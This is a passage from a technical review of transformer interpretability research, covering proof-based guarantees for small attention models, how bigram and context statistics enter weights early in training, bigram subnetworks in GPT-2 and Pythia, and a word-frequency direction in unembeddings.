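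GPT-2 small handles natural sentences of this kind with a chain of several types of attention heads. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be needlessly complex because those models learn many tasks at once. That may be part of the reason, but a model that reads real sentences also can't rely on words appearing in fixed positions.

Adding a layer changed the solution even on the artificial task. Adhikari trained a two-layer model with one head per layer, which performed about as well as the one-layer model with two heads. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100 percent, and removing it from the values reduced accuracy by 93 percent. The model had learned to feed one head into the other, although it could have used them independently, as the one-layer model did. A two-layer model may therefore lack a mechanism found in a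 one-layer model trained on the same 60 sequences.

### Reading the largest-number models

Gross and colleagues trained their 151 models to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one head and a width of 32. It was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 percent of the possible inputs, so its 99.9 percent accuracy over all inputs shows that it generalizes.

The QK table is close to rank 1. Its largest singular value is about 620 times the second, and the corresponding component depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. Each increase of 1 in that number raises the attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies the attention by 3.4. In the OV table, a number's effect on its own logit averages about 22 higher than its effect on other numbers' logits.

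These two facts explain most of what the models do. When the input is 40, 39, 39 and 39, 40 gets about 53 percent of the attention and the three copies of 39 share the rest. The head then favors 40 over 39 by about 1.5 (0.07 × 22). Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and about one input in 10,000 contains only numbers that small.

### From a reading to a proof

A proof has to cover all 16.8 million inputs without running the model on each. The main idea is to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Take the input 50, 20, 30, 10, and set position aside. For any wrong answer, multiply the gap between its logit and that of 50 by the sum of the exponentials. As in the analysis of one head's votes, the result is a sum of one term per number:

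$$f(50)+f(20)+f(30)+f(10)$$

This sum is the average of the sums for 50, 20, 20, 10 and 50, 30, 30, 10. If the gap is negative for both inputs, it is also negative for the original. Gross and colleagues handle position by assuming the least favorable order, which leaves about 180,000 cases to check.

This proof needs very little interpretation. In AXRP's *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, Gross said that its only insight is that the model gets the answer by attending to a single token, with everything else as an error term. The proof doesn't depend on that token being the largest number.

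Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies in all and tested their approach on another 604 models, all with longer inputs. The table gives average results for a vocabulary of 64 numbers. The longer proof is the one just described, and the shorter one also uses the summary that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies them.

| Numbers in the input | Operations to run every input | Operations for the longer proof | Accuracy guaranteed by the longer proof | Accuracy guaranteed by the shorter proof |
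|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2^{47}$ | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | $2^{54}$ | $2^{26}$ | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | $2^{86}$ | $2^{28}$ | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | $2^{148}$ | $2^{29}$ | 88.4% | 56.1% |

For 20 numbers, running a model on every input would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the longer proof takes under two minutes. The models' actual accuracy stays at 99.5 percent or higher throughout, so the drop in guaranteed accuracy comes from the proofs rather than the models.

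### Why the guarantees are loose

Some of the loss comes from combining worst cases that never occur together. To save time, the shorter proofs bound each part of the model separately, so they may assume one final number for the direct path and a different one for attention. One remedy is to move a part's average effect into the other calculation and take the worst case only over the small remainder. Without this step, the shorter proof's guarantee for four numbers drops from 70 to 35 percent.

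Another source of error is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. After they remove the main directions from each of the four matrices that make up the QK table, the remainder looks random and has little effect. Before scaling, scores within a row of the remainder differ by at most about 2, while moving from one number to the next changes the QK score by about 7. A proof can establish this by multiplying the matrices out, but a shorter proof is meant to avoid that computation. Multiplying the largest singular values of the four remainders gives a bound of about 47 instead of 2, and an error that large could reverse the order of numbers up to six apart. The Frobenius norm, a measure of matrix size that takes less computation, gives a bound of about 2,670, several times the difference between the scores of 0 and 63.

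Gross and colleagues found better methods that bound how much each row can vary. Proofs using these methods still guaranteed 67.5 percent accuracy when they multiplied out part of the product, but only 31.6 percent when they multiplied out none of it. The researchers could not compress the OV table, so every useful proof had to multiply it out in full.

The bounds also depend on how well the explanation fits the model. Among proofs of the same length that treat the QK table as rank 1, the bound tended to be higher for models whose table was closer to rank 1. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, closeness to rank 1 explained about 41 percent of the variation in the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability research, accordingly treats such proofs as a test of both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

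### Follow-up proofs

The most useful follow-up result comes from *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), which trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine permutations of five objects. A proof based on one explanation of how the networks work guaranteed nearly 100 percent accuracy for about half of them and guaranteed nothing (a lower bound of 0 percent) for the rest. Many networks in the second group departed from the explanation in identifiable ways, which accuracy alone would not have revealed.

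*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to an MLP in a model trained on modular addition. Earlier work had described this MLP's output but not how the MLP computes it. MLPs are harder to cover than a one-layer attention model's tables because they have a nonlinear step between their matrices. Gross told AXRP that multiplying the matrices out is practical even in a large model, but that with nonlinear steps in between, a proof has to account for all the ways those steps might interact.

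Gross and colleagues wrote each proof strategy by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a trained decomposition that describes many layers of a model with one set of sparse features. The proof treats each neuron in an MLP as responding to a single dominant feature and counts the influence of the others as error. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the dominant feature supplied only 30 percent of an average neuron's feature input. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised this to 60 percent while barely reducing reconstruction accuracy. The method gives meaningful bounds within single MLP layers, but the errors for the full model are still too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

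### The two experiments as evidence

The largest-number study is the stronger of the two. Its models generalized to unseen inputs, the results held across hundreds of training runs, and any gap in the explanation lowered a number that anyone can recompute. Adhikari's account relies on attention maps and projections, and the averaged maps suggested a behavior that a single layer can't have. This is a fault in the analysis rather than the choice of task, since the 60 sequences would be easy to check one by one.

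Even a small model can be hard to explain. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters trained on algorithmic tasks, published as challenging test cases for understanding a network completely.

Ordinary text also lacks several conditions that made the exact analysis possible. Both experiments drew their inputs uniformly from a short list of symbols, and every input had one right answer, known in advance. The models also had many dimensions relative to the size of their vocabularies. Adhikari's has one dimension for each token, and the largest-number models have one for every two. The text models of Elhage and colleagues have one for every 65, so far more of their table entries are likely to be side effects of compression. Irregularities of this kind already weakened the proofs for 64 numbers.

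## How bigram and context statistics enter the weights during training

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) calculated what the first few steps of training do to the weights of attention-only transformers trained on ordinary text. They found that early in training each weight matrix is close to a simple formula made of counts from that text, and that the first matrix to change becomes a bigram table.

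### The first three steps

Im and colleagues give every token its own dimension, so the model's width equals the size of its vocabulary. A single output matrix replaces $W_E$ and $W_U$. Each layer has one head, in which an attention matrix replaces $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and a value matrix replaces $W_V$ and $W_O$. The head also has weights that depend only on the distance between two positions. All weights start at zero. At each step, gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, averaged over the whole training set, and subtracts that slope times a learning rate $\eta$ from the weight.

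With every weight at zero, the model gives all $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. The first step corrects this according to how often each pair occurs. It sets the output matrix's entry for current token $a$ and next token $b$ to $\eta B_{ab}$, where

$$B_{ab} = P(a)\left(P(b\mid a) - \frac{1}{|V|}\right)$$

and $P(a)$ is the share of all tokens that are $a$. Subtracting $1/|V|$ centers the table, so each row adds up to zero.

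For the cycle from A to B to C in the zero-layer example, $B$ has an entry of 0.156 for each token's usual successor and −0.078 for the other two. The logits of the exact fit, 1.386 and −0.693, are in the same proportion, so further training only has to scale the table up. The proportions do not match in general, because $B$ follows the probabilities, while an exact fit needs their logarithms. The first step therefore ranks each token's successors correctly but gets the gaps between them wrong.

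The other matrices stay at zero in the first step. The value matrix affects the logits only through the output matrix, which is still zero, so its gradient is zero too. By the second step the output matrix is proportional to $\eta$, so the value matrix's gradient is as well, and multiplying by the learning rate gives a change proportional to $\eta^2$. The attention matrix can change only once both of the others are nonzero, because where a head attends makes no difference if the head writes nothing. In the third step its gradient is proportional to $\eta \times \eta^2$, so its first change is proportional to $\eta^4$.

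After $s$ steps, each matrix is approximately a fixed table of statistics multiplied by a number that grows with $s\eta$:

| Matrix | First changes in | Multiplier after many steps | Multiplier at $s\eta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | step 1 | $s\eta$ | 0.05 |
| Value | step 2 | $(s\eta)^2/2$ | 0.00125 |
| Attention | step 3 | $(s\eta)^4/8$ | 0.0000008 |

Other theoretical work has found a similar order. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis of word co-occurrence in which the first phase mainly trains the output layer, and a later study of simple formal languages in which attention also learns slowly at first.

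### The one-layer case

The attention matrix starts at zero, so the head at first attends equally to every token so far. The value matrix therefore learns from an average of the whole context. The relevant statistics form a table $\Phi$. Its entry for tokens $c$ and $a$ is the probability that the next token is $c$ and a randomly chosen token from the text so far is $a$, minus the average of that probability over all choices of $c$. In children's stories, the tokens most strongly linked to "fish" include "pond", "lake" and "fish" itself.

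Write $x$ for the current token as a row vector with a single 1, $x_j$ for the token at position $j$, and $A_j$ for the attention it gets. With $\tau = s\eta$, the logits of a one-layer model are approximately

$$z \approx \tau\, xB \;+\; \frac{\tau^3}{2}\sum_j A_j\, x_j\, \Phi^T B^T B$$

The first term is the direct path. The product $\Phi^T B^T B$ is the OV circuit. If the head attends to "pond", $\Phi^T$ maps it to words that tend to come later, such as "fish". Then $B^T$ maps "fish" to words that often come just before it, such as "big", and $B$ maps those to words that often follow them. Attending to "pond" therefore raises the logits of "fish" and of other words that often follow the same words as "fish".

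Im and colleagues call $B^T B$ the interchangeability mapping. In the stories, it links "happy" with "sad" and "excited", and "they" with "she" and "he". It appears in the formula because passing the error signal back through the output matrix to the value matrix contributes $B^T$, and passing the head's output forward through the output matrix contributes $B$.

Suppose the current token is $b$ and the next is $c$. Training raises the attention matrix's score from $b$ to an earlier token $a$ if attending to $a$ would raise the logit of $c$ more than attending to an average token from the context would. Averaged over the whole text, this makes $b$ attend to tokens that help predict what follows $b$. The distance weights follow the same rule, with distances in place of tokens.

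This resembles what Elhage and colleagues found in trained one-layer models, where `$\` attends to an earlier "lambda" because "lambda" often follows `$\`. Copying may also originate in $\Phi$. A word that has appeared once in a text is likely to appear again, so a token's link with itself in $\Phi$ tends to be strong.

In a deeper model, the theorem gives every layer the same leading terms, so all layers first learn what a single layer would learn and begin to differ only later.

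### Tests on stories and on Pythia

Im and colleagues compared the formulas with the weights of a three-layer attention-only model trained on TinyStories, with the 3,000 most common words as its vocabulary. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two proportional matrices and close to 0 for two large unrelated ones. At a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity stayed at or above 0.998 for all three kinds of matrix throughout 100 passes through the data. At a learning rate of 0.05, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for a uniform guess, to 5.35.

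For this model at the lower learning rate, the theorem covers only the first five of the 3,200 steps in 100 passes. Its error bound for the attention matrix is also larger than the leading term at that rate, so it doesn't guarantee the matrix's predicted form even in those five steps. The support for the formulas in longer runs, and for the attention formula in particular, comes from the experiments.

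The model was also far from fully trained. A loss of 5.35 corresponds to choosing among about 210 equally likely words. To find out what the model was relying on, Im and colleagues removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time:

| Component removed from | Loss |
|---|---|
| nothing | 5.35 |
| one attention matrix | 5.35 to 5.36 |
| one value matrix | 6.19 to 6.53 |
| the output matrix | 8.29 |

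Without its bigram component, the model did worse than a uniform guess. The attention components made almost no difference, so the model was probably still using a nearly uniform average of the context. The attention formula is accurate in this experiment, but the matrix it describes hardly affects the predictions yet.

Pythia-1.4B, an open 24-layer language model, has MLPs and several heads per layer, so Im and colleagues could not compare its weights with the formulas directly. Instead, they fed in each token by itself and recorded its vector at every layer. They then checked whether tokens with similar vectors also had similar rows in the predicted value table, which they computed from 100,000 samples of web text. They made a corresponding comparison for attention.

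Early in training, the agreement with Pythia was very strong in all layers, except for attention in the first layer. It then faded gradually, starting with the earlier layers. Of the three layers whose heads were examined individually, the middle one developed differences between heads the fastest. The agreement with Pythia is weaker evidence than the TinyStories comparison, because almost any sensible measure of word similarity would agree with Pythia to some extent, but it suggests that the early statistics are not peculiar to attention-only models.

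Real models also start with much larger weights than the theorem allows. One version of the theorem permits random starting weights, but for the TinyStories model their standard deviation could be at most about $2\times 10^{-13}$, compared with 0.02 in GPT-2. Ordinary models can't start near zero in this way because their direct path is a product of two matrices. If $W_E$ and $W_U$ were both zero, both would have zero gradient and never change, and the same is true of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The exact powers of $\eta$ therefore depend on having one matrix where a real model has two.

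### Why rare tokens learn slowly

The factor $P(a)$ in the bigram formula gives rare tokens smaller rows. A token that makes up 5 percent of the text gets a row 5,000 times as large as one that makes up 0.001 percent, if their successors are equally predictable. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, calculated how much this slows training when word frequencies follow Zipf's law, which says that the $k$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. Natural language roughly follows this law.

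Their model is an uncompressed bigram table for $d$ tokens, without the low-rank limit of a real zero-layer model. They trained it to reduce squared error instead of cross-entropy, which makes the mathematics much simpler. The best value for each entry is then $P(b\mid a)$ itself, and each step of gradient descent multiplies the entry's remaining error by

$$1 - \eta P(a)$$

The most common token limits the learning rate $\eta$, because its entries would overshoot by more at each step if $\eta$ were too large. Kunstner and Bach set $\eta$ to 1 divided by that token's frequency. Each step then multiplies the error for the $k$-th most common token by $1 - 1/k$, so halving the error takes about $0.7k$ steps, or 35,000 steps for the 50,000th token.

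This would matter little if rare tokens contributed little to the loss. But under Zipf's law, the 224 most common tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 make up only about half of the text. To reduce the excess loss (the loss above its minimum) to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its starting value, gradient descent needs about

$$\tfrac12\, d^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

steps when the vocabulary is large. For 50,000 tokens, the formula gives about 110 steps to remove half of the excess loss and about 8,500 to remove 90 percent. The smaller the target, the closer the number of steps comes to growing in proportion to the vocabulary.

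Sign descent avoids much of this delay. It moves every weight by the same amount at each step and uses the slope only to choose the direction, so the entries of rare tokens move as fast as those of common ones. Kunstner and Bach study it as a simpler stand-in for Adam, a standard optimizer for language models.

Sign descent changes every entry by the same fixed amount at each step, so an entry that has reached its target keeps jumping back and forth across it. To keep the sum of squared errors over a row's $d$ entries small, the step size has to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. The largest entries therefore need a number of steps proportional to $\sqrt d$ to reach their targets. For 50,000 tokens, sign descent with a well-chosen step size removes 90 percent of the excess loss in roughly 250 steps, about a thirtieth of what gradient descent needs.

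Kunstner and Bach checked the theory on real bigrams from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The losses of gradient descent and sign descent came close to the predicted curves. With a constant fitted for each curve, the number of steps needed grew with vocabulary size at the predicted rates. The advantage of sign descent depends on the long tail of rare words. If the frequency of the $k$-th most common word fell as $1/k^2$, gradient descent would need no more steps for a large vocabulary than for a small one, and sign descent would scale worse. The analysis leaves out momentum, which Adam uses, and the noise from training on small batches.

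Im and colleagues tested their predictions with cosine similarity, which gives most weight to large entries. If the story vocabulary follows Zipf's law and all words have equally predictable successors, the ten most common words account for about 94 percent of the sum of squared entries in $B$. A high similarity is therefore weak evidence that the rows for rare words match. Pythia's developers used Adam, whose first step moves every weight by about the same amount, so it wouldn't produce $B$ with its factor of $P(a)$. In the comparison with Pythia, Im and colleagues rescaled the rows of the predicted tables to the same length, which removes much of the frequency weighting.

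### The bigram stage of pretraining

Researchers observed an early bigram stage in language models well before there was a theory of it. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained two transformers, GPT-2 and BERT, and two LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. The predictions of all four first approached the unigram distribution, then the bigram distribution, and later moved away from both. During the unigram stage, predictions of some words got worse. Surprisal for "lollipop", which is rarer than the average token, rose above the level of a random guess before it fell.

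The formula for $B$ suggests a reason why unigrams come first. In the model of Im and colleagues, each current token has its own row, and the rows learn separately. Most real models have something that all tokens share, such as a common component in their embeddings or a bias on each logit. In the first step, a bias for token $b$ would change in proportion to the sum of $B_{ab}$ over all current tokens, which is

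$$P(b) - \frac{1}{|V|}$$

Every position in the text contributes to this sum, but only positions where $a$ is the current token contribute to row $a$. Overall word frequencies can therefore enter the weights much sooner than the bigrams of any single token.

Chang and Bergen saw no architectural reason for a transformer to go through a bigram stage, since its position vectors start out random and it has to learn which tokens are adjacent. The direct path is such a reason for GPT-2, but it can't explain the same stage in BERT. BERT predicts masked words from the words on both sides, and it can get information about those words only through attention.

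*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) describes a slightly different progression. Early in training, the models resembled a bag-of-words model, which uses recent words but ignores their order, and they later moved toward n-gram models. The uniform attention in Im and colleagues' theory also ignores order, though the bigram term comes first in their formulas.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained GPT-2 five times from different random starts. After 100 steps, 99.8 percent of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a period. After 1,000 steps, 86.5 percent of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". Around step 1,000, the models' surprisals were most similar to those of a unigram model, and later to those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models in turn. By step 10,000, most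 completions were coherent sentences.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, drawn from 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Transformers showed the same succession of n-gram peaks as Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that don't use standard attention, so the succession seems to come more from next-token prediction itself than from anything specific to transformers. After these peaks, larger models moved further away from short n-grams than smaller ones did.

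Michaelov and colleagues also predicted each model's log-probabilities from three quantities: a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context. Together these explained up to 98 percent of the variance, though that figure is less impressive because it comes from the stage when models mostly predict common words. The share later fell but stayed above half even in the largest models. Such a correlation shows that a model's predictions resemble n-gram statistics, but not that the model computes them.

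Some training stages correspond to the number of attention layers that a pattern requires. Bigrams need none, skip-trigrams need one, and induction heads normally need two. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes five stages that earlier researchers had found in one model. The model learned common bigrams first, then longer patterns, including some with gaps like those in skip-trigrams. Previous-token heads began to form next, followed by induction heads. The main change in the fifth stage is unknown.

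Training sometimes stalls at one stage before moving on. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies why this happens in a simplified two-layer transformer that has to estimate n-gram probabilities from its context. The gradient of the loss with respect to each weight is an average of the prediction error times the prediction's sensitivity to that weight. If this sensitivity depends only on the last few tokens, and the model already predicts as well as those tokens allow, the remaining errors average out to zero, which leaves almost no gradient for training to follow.

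Varre and colleagues proved that solutions based on shorter n-grams come close to meeting this condition when the text is long and the weights are large. In their experiments, the loss levelled off near the losses of those solutions. The bigram stage in the theory of Im and colleagues is different because the model can start using the context without a plateau. The value matrix's effect depends on all the earlier tokens, so the matrix has a nonzero gradient as soon as the output matrix is nonzero.

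Evidence is mixed on which layers store the early statistics. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained GPT-2-style models to complete sentences from artificial grammars. Early in training, the models used bigram and trigram statistics, and only the first few layers were active. The theorem of Im and colleagues instead predicts the same changes in every layer. Unlike the models in the theorem, Parley's had MLPs and ordinary embeddings and were trained with Adam, and any of these differences could explain the discrepancy.

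Statistics learned early in training don't always remain useful. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer attention-only model to label images from examples in its input. Early in training, the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output helped reduce the loss, perhaps through skip-trigrams. By the end, removing that contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, because induction heads in the second layer had taken over. Bigram weights seem to last longer and are still present in fully trained language models.

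## Pruning and ablation: the bigram subnetworks of trained language models

A trained language model with hundreds of millions of weights contains a small subset that predicts bigrams almost on its own. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen report such subsets in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about a billion parameters. They switched off most of a model's weights, left the rest at their trained values, and compared the remaining network's predictions with a bigram table.

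### Learning which weights to keep

The search gives every weight $i$ an adjustable number $m_i$, which starts at 0 and determines a mask value between 0 and 1:

$$M_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m_i/T}}$$

The model runs with each weight multiplied by its mask value, and gradient descent changes only the numbers $m_i$. At every step, the search divides the temperature $T$ by 1.001, which pushes the mask values toward 0 or 1. If $m_i$ stays at 0.05, the mask value is 0.51 at $T=1$ and 0.9994 after 5,000 steps. After 5,000 to 10,000 steps, the search ends with mask values close enough to 0 or 1 to round.

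The search minimizes

$$\text{cross-entropy}\big(P(\cdot\mid a),\,Q_M\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i M_i}{|M|}$$

where $P(\cdot\mid a)$ is the bigram distribution after the current token, $Q_M$ is the masked model's prediction, and $|M|$ is the number of weights that the mask covers. The second term penalizes keeping weights. With $\lambda = 100$, keeping another 1 percent of the weights pays off only if it lowers the cross-entropy by at least 1 nat.

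The mask doesn't cover the embedding matrix, the unembedding matrix or the normalization parameters, so the direct path stays active. The inputs are ordinary web text in sequences of 128 tokens, so the masked model's predictions also must not depend on any token before the current one.

Chang and Bergen measure success by the correlation between the masked model's surprisals and those of a bigram model. Complete models already score between 0.58 and 0.74, because tokens that are surprising after the previous word alone are often surprising in context too. The best subnetworks score between 0.961 and 0.987. The correlation stops improving at roughly 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model, and much smaller subnetworks come close:

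| Model | Weights kept | Share of non-embedding weights | Correlation with bigram surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.90 million | 1.07% | 0.952 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.73 million | 0.10% | 0.946 |
| Pythia 160M | 7.2 million | 8.5% | 0.953 |
| Pythia 1B | 1.4 million | 0.17% | 0.959 |

A correlation of 0.95 leaves about 10 percent of the variance unexplained, so the subnetworks are good but imperfect bigram models. The percentages exclude the embedding and unembedding matrices, which remain fully in use. In Pythia 1B, these matrices have about 200 million weights, nearly 150 times as many as the subnetwork.

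### Where the weights are

At the end of Pythia 1B's training, 82.1 percent of the subnetwork's weights are in MLPs, and the first MLP has more of them than any other layer. The other 17.9 percent are in attention layers, with 11.6 percent in value and output matrices and 6.3 percent in query and key matrices.

A head with no query weights gives every position the same score and averages over the whole text. A bigram predictor has no use for earlier tokens, so it needs some query and key weights to attend only to the current one. This may be why the search keeps a few.

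The subnetworks persist well beyond the early stage of training in which a model's predictions resemble bigrams. In Pythia 1B they are most compact around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model comes closest to bigram predictions. An estimated 500,000 weights are then enough for a correlation of 0.949. At the last step (143,000), the same number of weights gives 0.919, and a larger share of the subnetwork is in attention layers. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training partly reuses the bigram weights for finer predictions, which makes the bigram information harder to extract.

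### A turn in the first layer

Chang and Bergen recorded each layer's vectors for 128,000 tokens to see where the embedding of the current token turns into a prediction of the next. For each layer, they fitted one linear map from its vectors back to the token embeddings and another from its vectors to the final layer's.

They then measured how much each map rotates its input, using its eigenvalues. A pair of complex eigenvalues $a \pm bi$ corresponds to a rotation by an angle whose tangent is $b/a$. For instance, the matrix

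$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues $1 \pm i$, so it rotates the plane by 45 degrees and also stretches it. The median angle over all eigenvalues serves as a rough distance between a layer's vectors and the embeddings or final vectors.

In GPT-2 large, the first layer increases the angle to the input from 0 to 56.2 degrees and reduces the angle to the output from 70.5 to 46.3. The bigram subnetworks reproduce this turn from the input toward the output. In Pythia 160M's bigram subnetwork, the angle to the input rises from 0 to 47.0 degrees and the angle to the output falls from 68.5 to 34.5. Random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each part of the model turn much less. GPT-2's tied embeddings make some turn of this kind necessary, but the Pythia models also turn, even though their input and output embedding matrices are separate.

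The median angle can miss some changes. A shear, which turns a square into a slanted parallelogram, changes the direction of most vectors, but its eigenvalues are real and its angle is zero. Chang and Bergen also made a comparison that does not depend on angles, measuring how similar the spread of the vectors is between each pair of layers. Pythia 1B's subnetwork recreated much of the full model's pattern, including a break after the embeddings. In a random subnetwork of the same size, all the layers looked nearly identical, because so few randomly chosen weights barely change the vectors.

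### What is left of the zero-layer picture

If a zero-layer model survived unchanged inside a deep one, the direct path alone would predict bigrams. Chang and Bergen tested this by setting every weight that the mask covers to zero. They also tried fitting one linear map between the embedding and the unembedding. The table gives the correlations with bigram surprisal, including those for a GPT-2 small that Chang, Tu and Bergen had trained themselves:

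| What runs | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 0.690 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| Direct path alone | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Direct path with a fitted linear map | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |
| Best bigram subnetwork | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

The direct path alone matches bigram statistics no better than the complete model does, and in Pythia 160M it matches them much worse. This would be expected if training fits the direct path only to supply what the layers don't. A deep model therefore does much of its bigram prediction outside the direct path, which is the only path in a zero-layer model.

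The difference looks smaller in the third row, where a linear map $L$ is added between the embedding and unembedding matrices. The scores then come from $W_U L W_E$, and since $L W_E is another embedding matrix, this is still a zero-layer model, apart from normalization. So in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 small, the two trained matrices already contain most of the bigram information, but the vectors need a rotation before $W_U$ can decode it, and the first layer provides one.

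In Pythia 160M, a linear map isn't enough, and the model needs an MLP's nonlinearity. If the first layer's attention adds nothing from earlier tokens, the first MLP's output depends only on the current token. The sum of the embedding and that output then acts as a better embedding, and in a deep model it is probably a closer counterpart to the zero-layer model's $W_E$ than the embedding matrix is. *Copy Suppression* used a similar substitute.

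### Does the search find a function or build one?

A mask search over Pythia 1B chooses whether to keep or remove each of 805 million weights. With so many choices, it might assemble a bigram predictor from weights that do something else in the complete model.

Chang and Bergen's results support this suspicion. In untrained models with random weights, the search still found subnetworks with correlations between 0.76 and 0.90. When they added trained embeddings and left everything else random, the correlations rose to between 0.965 and 0.986, almost as high as in fully trained models. They ran these comparisons without the penalty on kept weights, in which case the search usually keeps about half the weights. A comparison under a strong penalty would be more informative, because a random network may need far more weights to reach the same correlation.

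The bigram subnetwork's location in the first MLP is also weak evidence that training stored bigrams there. The first MLP has the largest share of the subnetwork in the untrained Pythia 1B too, possibly because gradients are larger in early layers.

The ablation experiments are better evidence that the chosen weights matter to the trained model. When Chang and Bergen removed each bigram subnetwork, the loss rose sharply. Removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the model had almost no effect. Without its subnetwork, GPT-2 large produced only line breaks after the prompt "This is a sentence that".

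They also used the same search to prune each model to a small network that matches the full model's predictions, rather than bigram predictions, as closely as possible. In Pythia 1B, the pruned network has 0.93 percent of the non-embedding weights and contains 38.0 percent of the bigram subnetwork. That is 15.3 times the overlap expected by chance, after accounting for the fact that both searches tend to keep weights in the same parts of the model. In the other models, the overlap was 3.8 to 12.7 times chance. Removing a bigram subnetwork did about as much damage as removing a slightly larger pruned network, and sometimes more.

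Some of this overlap is expected. When the pruning is severe, the pruned network's surprisals correlate more with bigram surprisals than with those of the model it is supposed to imitate. The two searches therefore have nearly the same target and should choose many of the same weights. The overlap still shows that bigram prediction is close to the best use of a very small number of weights.

The ablations also don't show what the weights do in the complete model. A model that had lost only its ability to predict bigrams could still use the rest of the context, but the damaged models repeated a single common token. The removed weights probably do something that all the later layers rely on, such as the turn in the first layer. The random sets match the subnetworks in the number and location of their weights but not in influence, and any search limited to few weights will favor influential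 ones.

Chang and Bergen do not claim that a complete model first predicts bigrams and then refines them, and they point out that the available tests for such intermediate predictions are unreliable. Applying $W_U$ directly to an early layer's vectors misses many of these predictions. Fitting a linear map first, as Lopardo and colleagues did with tied and untied models, can find too many, since the map extracts bigrams even from raw embeddings. Chang and Bergen also say that other weights may hold the same bigram information, and cite earlier work that found neurons in every layer that respond to one token and promote its likely successors.

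Their main proposal, which doesn't depend on settling this, is to use a bigram subnetwork as a simple base for testing whether a circuit can do its job unaided. Researchers usually test a circuit by removing it from a complete model, which only shows whether the model needs it. Someone who has identified a pair of induction heads, for example, could add them to the subnetwork and see whether the predictions change from plain bigrams to bigrams plus copying. If the predictions don't change in this way, the heads must depend on other parts of the model.

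### Word frequencies as a single direction

A bigram table also includes the overall frequency of each token, since

$$\log P(b\mid a) = \log P(b) + \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

The first term is the same for every current token $a$, and the second is the pointwise mutual information that word2vec's vectors approximate. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that large language models keep the first term in a very simple form. There is one vector $d$ for which

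$$u_b\cdot d \approx \log P(b) + \text{constant}$$

for most tokens $b$, where $u_b$ is again the token's row in $W_U$. Finding $d$ takes only the unembedding matrix, token counts from a large body of text and one least-squares fit. It worked in all four model families they examined, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia, with sizes from 0.4 to 405 billion parameters.

A fit with thousands of adjustable coordinates can succeed by accident, so Liu and colleagues repeated the fit on untrained weights. The resulting distribution was almost as far from the true frequencies as a uniform distribution. In Pythia, the mismatch fell about tenfold within a few hundred training steps. This direction may be the shared component that lets models learn word frequencies before bigrams.

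The vector $y$ that reaches the unembedding is the sum of a multiple of $d$ and a remainder at right angles to it, $y = \lambda d + y_{\text{context}}$, where $\lambda$ now measures how strongly the prediction relies on word frequencies. Each term adds to the logits separately, so

$$p(b) \;\propto\; P(b)^{\lambda}\, e^{\,u_b\cdot y_{\text{context}}}$$

If one token is 100 times as common as another, the first factor favors it 10 to 1 when $\lambda = 0.5$ and not at all when $\lambda = 0$. When $\lambda$ is negative, the first factor favors the rarer token.

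Liu and colleagues measured $\lambda$ at each position in 200 Wikipedia passages and found that it starts high and falls as the passage goes on. Shuffling a passage's tokens keeps $\lambda$ high throughout, and splicing in a different article makes it jump back up, so it depends on how informative the context is rather than how long. Larger models generally have lower values, and in Llama 3.1 70B the value drops below zero. Lowering $\lambda$ by hand improved a small Llama model's results on school math problems, and raising it made them worse.

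The split does not fully separate frequency from context. The remainder is at right angles to $d$, but its logits can still favor common tokens because $W_U$ does not preserve right angles. A value of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that a prediction ignores token frequencies.

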